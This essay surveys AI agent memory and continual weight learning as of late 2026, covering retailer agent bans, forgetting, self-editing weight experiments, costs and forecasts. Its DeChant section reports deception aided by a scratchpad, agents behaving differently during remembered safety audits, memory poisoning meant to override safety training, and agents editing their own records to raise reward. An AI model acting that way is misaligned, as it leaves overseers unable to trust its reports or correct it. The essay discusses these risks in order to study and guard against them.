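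Other companies had acted earlier. eBay introduced a rule against agents that buy without human review in late 2025, according to Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025). eBay first put the rule in a file of instructions for automated visitors, which is only advisory, and has since added a similar rule to its user agreement. Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026. JPMorgan Chase also blocks agents, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*.

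But many businesses want at least some agents as customers. Walmart has partnered with Muse, and Expedia and Booking work with OpenAI, according to *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform* in The Indian Express. Southwest lets ChatGPT users look up its flights. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an e-commerce analyst, told Modern Retail that he expected every retailer to accept agents from its partners and refuse the rest.

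These rules also apply to agents without memory, but they make memory less useful. An agent that can't enter a site can't use a remembered seat preference there or learn from its mistakes there. If Kaziukėnas is right, agents from companies with many partners will collect more useful experience than those from small competitors, whatever the quality of their memory systems.

So far, bans don't seem to be the main limit on purchases by agents. Agents placed 500 food orders and booked four rides on Uber in the week of Halloween, about one in 635,000 of its 320 million trips and deliveries. The count may miss agents that use an ordinary browser, but even a hundred times as many would be a tiny share. Either few people want an agent to shop for them yet, or the agents aren't good enough at it.

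### DeChant's risks and principles

The errors and attacks described above involve memory that fails or that someone has tampered with. DeChant was also concerned about memory that works as intended, and described four risks:

- **Deception.** To keep up a lie for weeks, an agent has to remember what it did and what it has told people. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. A scratchpad that lasts for one session is only a crude form of memory, so this is indirect evidence.
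- **Unwanted retention.** Someone could use a household robot's memories to spy on the rest of the family, and companies or governments could search them for their own purposes.
- **Unpredictability.** Nobody can know before release which events an agent will remember or how it will use them. DeChant imagines a robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. When it later has to bake cookies, it enters the neighbour's flat without realising that the owner had asked permission.
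- **Better awareness of its situation.** An agent that remembers past safety audits might learn when they happen or what they contain, and behave differently during them.

DeChant acknowledged that many of these risks had not yet appeared in deployed models, but warned that someone might deliberately assemble a set of memories that leads a model to ignore its safety training. The memory-poisoning experiments have since strengthened the case for taking unpredictability seriously.

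The same records could make agents safer. People can't watch everything an agent does, but they could ask it what it did, search its history for dangerous actions, and use that history to work out why it acted as it did. A government could check that a customer had not put a system to military use. An agent's past is also easier to keep from it than most other information, because the past isn't on the internet. All these benefits depend on records that are complete and accurate, and DeChant proposed four principles to keep them that way. Current products follow some of them better than others:

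| DeChant's principle | Current products |
|---|---|
| People can interpret the memories | Mostly followed. Products generally keep memories as text, but ChatGPT shows users only a summary of their profile |
| Users can add and delete memories | Partly followed. ChatGPT users can correct their profile, but users of dots can't delete individual memories |
| People can separate the memories from the rest of the system | Mostly followed, because the memories are outside the model's weights |
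| Agents can't edit their own memories | Often broken |

The fourth principle is meant to stop an agent from changing the record instead of improving its work. If an agent's reward depends on its own account of what it did, editing that account may be the easiest way to increase the reward. Yet Anthropic's memory tool lets the model change and delete its files, and dreaming replaces old notes with new ones. AAIF's *Agent memory* describes how OpenClaw, another agent system, can prompt an agent to write important information into its memory files before compaction.

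Developers have a good reason to break this rule. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, an agent that never retired old memories did worse than one with no memory. A system could satisfy both concerns by keeping a log that the surrounding software writes and the agent can't alter, alongside working notes that the agent can revise. Investigators could then compare the notes with the log. Muse's record of its actions might serve as such a log, provided that Muse can't change it. For privacy, users would still need to be able to delete log entries, which DeChant admits is in some tension with the fourth principle. Companies have already released agents that edit their own notes.

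## The next step: models that keep learning in their weights

Agents that edit their own notes still run on fixed weights. Weight learning would change those weights, so that a model could get better at a job by doing it. Several research methods now do this on a small scale, but a company that wants to sell such a model has to solve problems that don't arise when memory is stored in text files.

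### What notes leave out

In a June 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, its host, Dwarkesh Patel, imagined teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn this way, however good the notes became, because a player has to blow, listen and adjust.

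Patel had run into the same problem in office work. He had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated them five out of ten. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs, its later suggestions improved, but it lost that understanding of his taste at the end of the session. Compaction didn't reliably preserve what the model had learned either. Claude Code would often undo an improvement that he and the model had worked out, because the compacted summary left out the reason for it.

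The saxophone example exaggerates the problem for most agents. An agent can record in one sentence that refunds fail because of a currency setting, and Patel accepts that written notes work better for software engineering than for other work. His argument is strongest for judgement that people can't explain, such as knowing which moment of an interview will make a good clip.

Notes also cost money each time the model reads them. Suppose a customer service agent has 20,000 tokens of notes and answers 1,000 requests a day. At $3 per million tokens, reading the notes costs $60 a day, or $6 with a 90% discount for reused text. Knowledge in the weights would add nothing to the cost of a request. But $6 a day doesn't pay for much training, so cost alone is a weak reason to change the weights unless the notes are very long or the agent handles a very large number of requests.

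### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a model on something new can destroy what it already knew. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and a model with two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose a shop predicts delivery times with this formula:

days = w₁ + w₂ · x

Here x is 1 for a parcel going abroad and 0 for a domestic one.

1. At first the shop sells only abroad, where delivery takes 10 days. Both weights start at 0, and training raises them equally until w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 5. The prediction is 5 + 5 = 10 days, which is correct.
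2. The shop begins to sell at home, where delivery takes 2 days, and trains the model on domestic parcels only. Because x is 0, only w₁ affects the prediction, and training lowers it to 2.
3. The model is now right about domestic parcels. For parcels going abroad it predicts 2 + 5 = 7 days, although nothing about those deliveries has changed.

The weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 8 would get both kinds of parcel right. Training on a mixture of old and new deliveries would find them, but training on the new ones alone would not necessarily do so. A language model has billions of weights, and many of them affect many abilities at once, so an insurer that trained its agent every night on English claims might gradually make the agent's French worse, and nobody would notice until a French customer wrote in.

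Mixing in old examples is the obvious remedy, but it requires storing those examples and paying to train on them again each time. A company that only downloaded a model's weights doesn't have the original training data.

### The dispute over learning on the job

Patel called the lack of continual learning, or weight learning, a "huge huge problem". He guessed that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with him that the lack of continual learning is a bottleneck, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

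In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added that AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. If models were about to learn such things on the job, he reasoned, nobody would need to teach them in advance. He also described a dinner at which a biologist mentioned having to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained for that. Patel argued that every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that no one will build a training pipeline for each small task in each laboratory.

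Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed on both counts. He told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), that practice environments aren't meant to cover every skill. Early language models picked up abilities nobody had taught them once their training text was broad enough, and he expects the same from broad practice. He also said that models with a million tokens of context are "very good at learning and adapting within that context". In August 2025 he had suggested that continual learning might be easier than it seemed. By February he doubted that it was necessary, and he suggested that leaving it out might make AI systems safer.

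Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, took a position between the two in a reply to Patel's June essay. He thought models could learn from practice much as people do, by noticing whether something went well and adjusting. Models were worse than people at judging their own work and needed far more examples, but he saw these as differences of degree. He also thought lack of learning usually wasn't the main obstacle. Agents in mid-2025 couldn't match a software engineer who had three hours, mostly because they got confused or were bad at acting on their own.

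Greenblatt's last point has held up well. Public models have now reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's tasks without weight learning. That is also evidence for Amodei's view that long contexts can achieve a lot. But those self-contained tasks don't test whether an agent improves over six months in the same job, which is what Patel asked for.

Another reply, to the December essay, offers a way around the models' need for so many examples. Suppose an AI needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, but 20,000 copies of it do that job and pool what they learn. The copies would then learn in a twentieth of the time a person takes, or about nine days instead of six months. The writer admitted that this fails when the copies can't all practise, and gave winning a war as an example.

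Pooled learning also fails for Patel's video editor, because 20,000 copies of a model can't learn the tastes of the Dwarkesh Podcast's audience from 20,000 different audiences. It works for skills that many employers share, but an AI company can add those when it trains its next model. Weight learning is most useful when the knowledge belongs to one employer, but then each employer needs its own weights, which is the most expensive arrangement to run.

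Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, questioned whether models need to keep learning in their weights for AI to change the economy. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he argued that people would reorganise work around what existing models do well. The spread of agents that keep notes is consistent with that, but it doesn't show how much further agents could spread if they learned in their weights.

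### Methods for changing weights after release

Titans, a design that Google researchers published around the start of 2025, gives a model an extra memory network whose weights change as it reads. Leaving out a term that carries surprise over from one moment to the next, the rule is:

M_new = (1 − α) · M_old − θ · g

M stands for the memory's weights. The gradient g measures how the memory's error on the new text depends on each weight, so surprising text causes a bigger change. θ scales the change, and α sets how fast old content fades. Titans could find a fact hidden in more than 2 million tokens of text. In those tests it learned from the text it was searching, so the result is closer to a longer context window than to a memory of last month's work.

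Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, extends the idea to parts that change at many speeds. Fast parts adapt to the current text, while slow ones change rarely and preserve older knowledge. Google's test model, Hope, predicted text better than Titans and a standard model of the same size. Both designs require a company to build its model differently from the start.

Another approach is to update only a few weights. In October 2025, researchers at Meta and elsewhere gave a model a memory layer with a very large number of slots, and for each new fact trained only the slots that the fact activated much more than ordinary text did. The model's score on older questions fell by 89% after ordinary training on the new facts and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on instead of the full set of weights. Training only the selected slots reduced the drop to 11%, and the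 model learned the new facts just as well. This is the most direct evidence that catastrophic forgetting can be reduced, though an 11% loss would still add up if it happened every night.

SEAL, from MIT, has the model write its own study material. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* describes two loops:

1. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes notes on it, such as facts that follow from the text. The program trains the model on those notes and tests it without the passage.
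2. In the outer loop, the program keeps the notes that raised the score and trains the model to write more like them.

Before any training, the model answered about 33% of questions about the passages correctly. Training on the passages barely helped, while training on SEAL's notes raised the score to 47%. SEAL's notes also worked better than notes from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. But El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that when SEAL trained on one passage after another, it did considerably worse on the earlier ones.

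Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* describes a way to skip the training. A separate network reads a document and produces a LoRA add-on for the main model in less than a second. With it, the main model found facts almost perfectly in documents five times as long as its context window. This could make updates fast enough for daily use, but the method turns documents into weights, whereas Patel's complaint was about skills that nobody has written down.

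*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues from recent research that models that keep learning in their weights may be closer than most people assume, if the methods scale up. Most of the experiments in that research used small models and short sequences of updates. A product would need to handle thousands of updates in a row without serious damage to the model.

### Two models edited without training

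In November 2026, two groups changed a language model's weights without training it. Researchers at MIT published the first result on 2 November. They gave GPT-6 Astra access to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, through a Python program. Astra examined the small model's answers to practice problems and changed 131,072 of the small model's 0.8 billion weights, or 0.016%. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

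Most of the gain came from making the model repeat itself less. The edit cut the share of answers that hit the 32,768-token limit, usually because of repetition, from 93% to 33.1%, according to the Russian article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026). A model that finishes only 7% of its answers can hardly score much above 7%, even if it could solve the problems. The edit also raised the score on a test of following instructions from 21% to 62.3%, which makes sense if repetition had been spoiling those answers too. Astra did not significantly improve mathematics performance on Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely repeats itself.

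In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) reproduced several of MIT's other experiments, in which Astra wrote small game-playing networks from scratch. They are more reserved about the Qwen result, citing an analysis in which the gain shrinks sharply when the model picks its words with different random settings, probably because some settings break the loops without any edit.

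The second result is closer to a model that improves itself. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice problems. It could write code and test an edited version of itself, but the program blocked every form of training. A session went roughly like this:

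1. The model received a report on its failures. In one session, 80.5% of its answers had run out of tokens, and 96% of those it finished were correct.
2. It compared its internal calculations for finished and unfinished answers, and wrote code that changed some of the weights.
3. The original and edited versions answered the same practice problems, and the model dropped edits that made things worse.
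4. The program tested the remaining edit once on practice problems that the model hadn't been able to use. The model then submitted the edit or withdrew it.

Eight sessions of this kind produced three edits and five withdrawals. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new problems, with eight attempts at each. It changed every layer of one type by adding 0.5 to a setting that helps control how quickly the layer loses earlier text. Fewer answers then ran out of tokens.

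The results depended heavily on model size. A model from the same family with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 27-billion-weight model could also partly repair a damaged copy of itself. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. The model's repair raised it to 33%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged version. The model correctly identified the damaged matrix but also changed 19 others. Its change to the damaged matrix alone would have restored accuracy to 55%.

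Neither experiment is an example of learning from daily use. Both began with practice problems that had known answers, whereas an agent at work often can't tell whether it did well. Both mainly fixed a model's habit of not finishing, which let it use ability it already had instead of teaching it facts about a user or an employer. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the improvements didn't build on one another, because every session started again from the original weights. Their chart shows accuracy rising from session to session, but it plots the best version so far rather than each session's result.

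Such edits may not need a language model. In *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, Yao (2026) built a fixed procedure that measures a network's weights and picks from a short list of repairs. It chose correctly in 83.3% of cases, compared with 33.3% for a 27-billion-weight language model with the same tools. Success with one model also doesn't imply reliability. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested leading agents on 42 tasks and found that they could write small control networks but couldn't yet patch language models.

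A less publicised experiment comes closer to learning a task. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026), leading models studied how a weaker model responds to examples in its context window, then wrote the same effect into its weights. The weaker model could then do the task without the examples, about as well as after ordinary training on them. It did worse when the wording of the request changed, which would be a serious weakness with real customers.

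### What changing weights would cost a company

Companies can serve a chatbot cheaply partly because all users share the same weights. A machine reads the weights from its memory once and uses them to answer many people at the same time. If 50 customers each had their own full copy, the machine would have to read 50 copies to answer them all.

The table shows how large the difference in storage is, assuming a model with 27 billion weights at two bytes each, a LoRA add-on one-thousandth of the model's size, and a text profile of 2,000 tokens.

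| What the company keeps for each customer | Size | 1,000 business customers | 1.2 billion ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text profile | 8 kilobytes | 8 megabytes | about 10 terabytes |
| LoRA add-on | 54 megabytes | 54 gigabytes | about 65,000 terabytes |
| Full copy of the weights | 54 gigabytes | 54 terabytes | about 65 million terabytes |

Storing a separate full copy of the model for each consumer isn't feasible. Add-ons look affordable for business customers, since a thousand of them take up no more space than one extra copy of the model, and customers on the same machine can still share the main weights. The leading models are probably much larger than the one assumed here, which would raise the figures in the last two rows. The company would also have to keep training the add-ons, which would cost more than storing them.

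An add-on works only with the weights it was trained with, while a text file still works after the company replaces the model. Mowshowitz asked in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* what would happen to a model's learning "when the model resets every two months". A customer with an add-on would have to keep all the material used to train it and pay to train a new one, or stay on an old model while competitors moved to a better one.

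Safety testing would have to change too. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that doesn't change. If 1,000 customers each updated their model nightly, there would be 365,000 new versions a year. Even if only one update in 10,000 did serious harm, about 37 of those versions would be harmful. A quick test would catch an update that wipes out a model's ability to do mathematics, but it could easily miss one that makes the model slightly more willing to help with fraud.

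Fan and colleagues want every version a model makes of itself to be tested for safety and "confirmed by a person before it is used", as quoted in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). People could do this for eight sessions in a laboratory, but not 1,000 times a night. A company could approve updates in batches, or limit them to a part of the model that can't affect its refusals, but the model would learn more slowly or learn less.

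Deletion is the hardest problem if customers share the updated weights. Suppose a company trains its model every night on the day's conversations, and on 1 December a user asks it to remove everything she has written since 1 March. Because nobody can reliably cut her data out of the weights, the safe option is to go back to the version from the end of February and repeat 275 nights of training without her data. If each user has a separate add-on, the company can delete hers, which may be the best practical argument for add-ons. Planted information would be as hard to remove from shared weights as personal data, and it would be harder to find there than in a text file.

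All of this gives companies good reasons to improve notes first.

### Products and forecasts in December 2026

No major assistant or personal agent, including ChatGPT, Claude, Muse and dots, is known to change its weights in response to an individual user. Amodei said in February that deployed agents had fixed weights, and the memory features released since store text. Some companies let customers train a model on their own data, but somebody has to prepare the data and start the training, so the model isn't learning from its work.

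The nearest exception comes from Cursor, which makes a program for writing code. In September 2025, it described how it updated the weights of its autocomplete model several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted. But every user shares the model, it does only one thing, and each accepted or rejected suggestion gives a clear signal that most office work doesn't provide.

Several people have made dated forecasts, and two of them fall due this month:

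| Forecast | How to judge it | Standing on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, December 2025: AI companies will probably release something in 2026 that they call continual learning | What the companies call it | Not clearly fulfilled; OpenAI and Anthropic named their closest features "dreaming", and these rewrite text |
| Sholto Douglas of Anthropic: continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 | No test given | Almost certainly wrong for weight learning |
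| Daniel Kokotajlo, June 2025: 50% by the end of 2028 | Patel's test, below | Open |
| Patel, June 2025: 50% by 2032 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person; for example, after six months an AI video editor understands its employer's preferences as well as a human editor would | Open |

Douglas could argue that good notes and long contexts are a satisfying solution, and without a stated test nobody can prove him wrong. Amodei gave no date when he said the problem is easier than it seems, so his claim can't be proved wrong either. Patel also wrote in December that human-level learning might take another five to ten years after the first releases, which is close to his earlier estimate.

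Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, accepted most of Patel's reasoning in a comment on the June essay. But he put the date four years earlier because he expects AI to speed up AI research once it can do most of the programming. In the scenario, companies retrain their models every week and then every day, partly on real work, and find a more elegant method in the middle of 2027. The premise has held up well so far, since METR's time horizons are now doubling about twice as fast as their long-run trend. Even with faster research, though, companies would still need to test each new version and be able to delete a customer's data.

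The forecasts by Patel and Kokotajlo also concern results rather than methods, so an agent with excellent notes and a very long context window could pass the video editor test without any change to its weights. A forecast about weight learning needs its own test, such as whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta offers a general-purpose agent whose weights change at least weekly because of each customer's own use, and says so publicly. A probability of about 15% that this happens by the end of 2027 seems reasonable. Small add-ons already work in the laboratory and business customers could afford them, but no company has announced such a product, and each new model would make the old add-ons useless.
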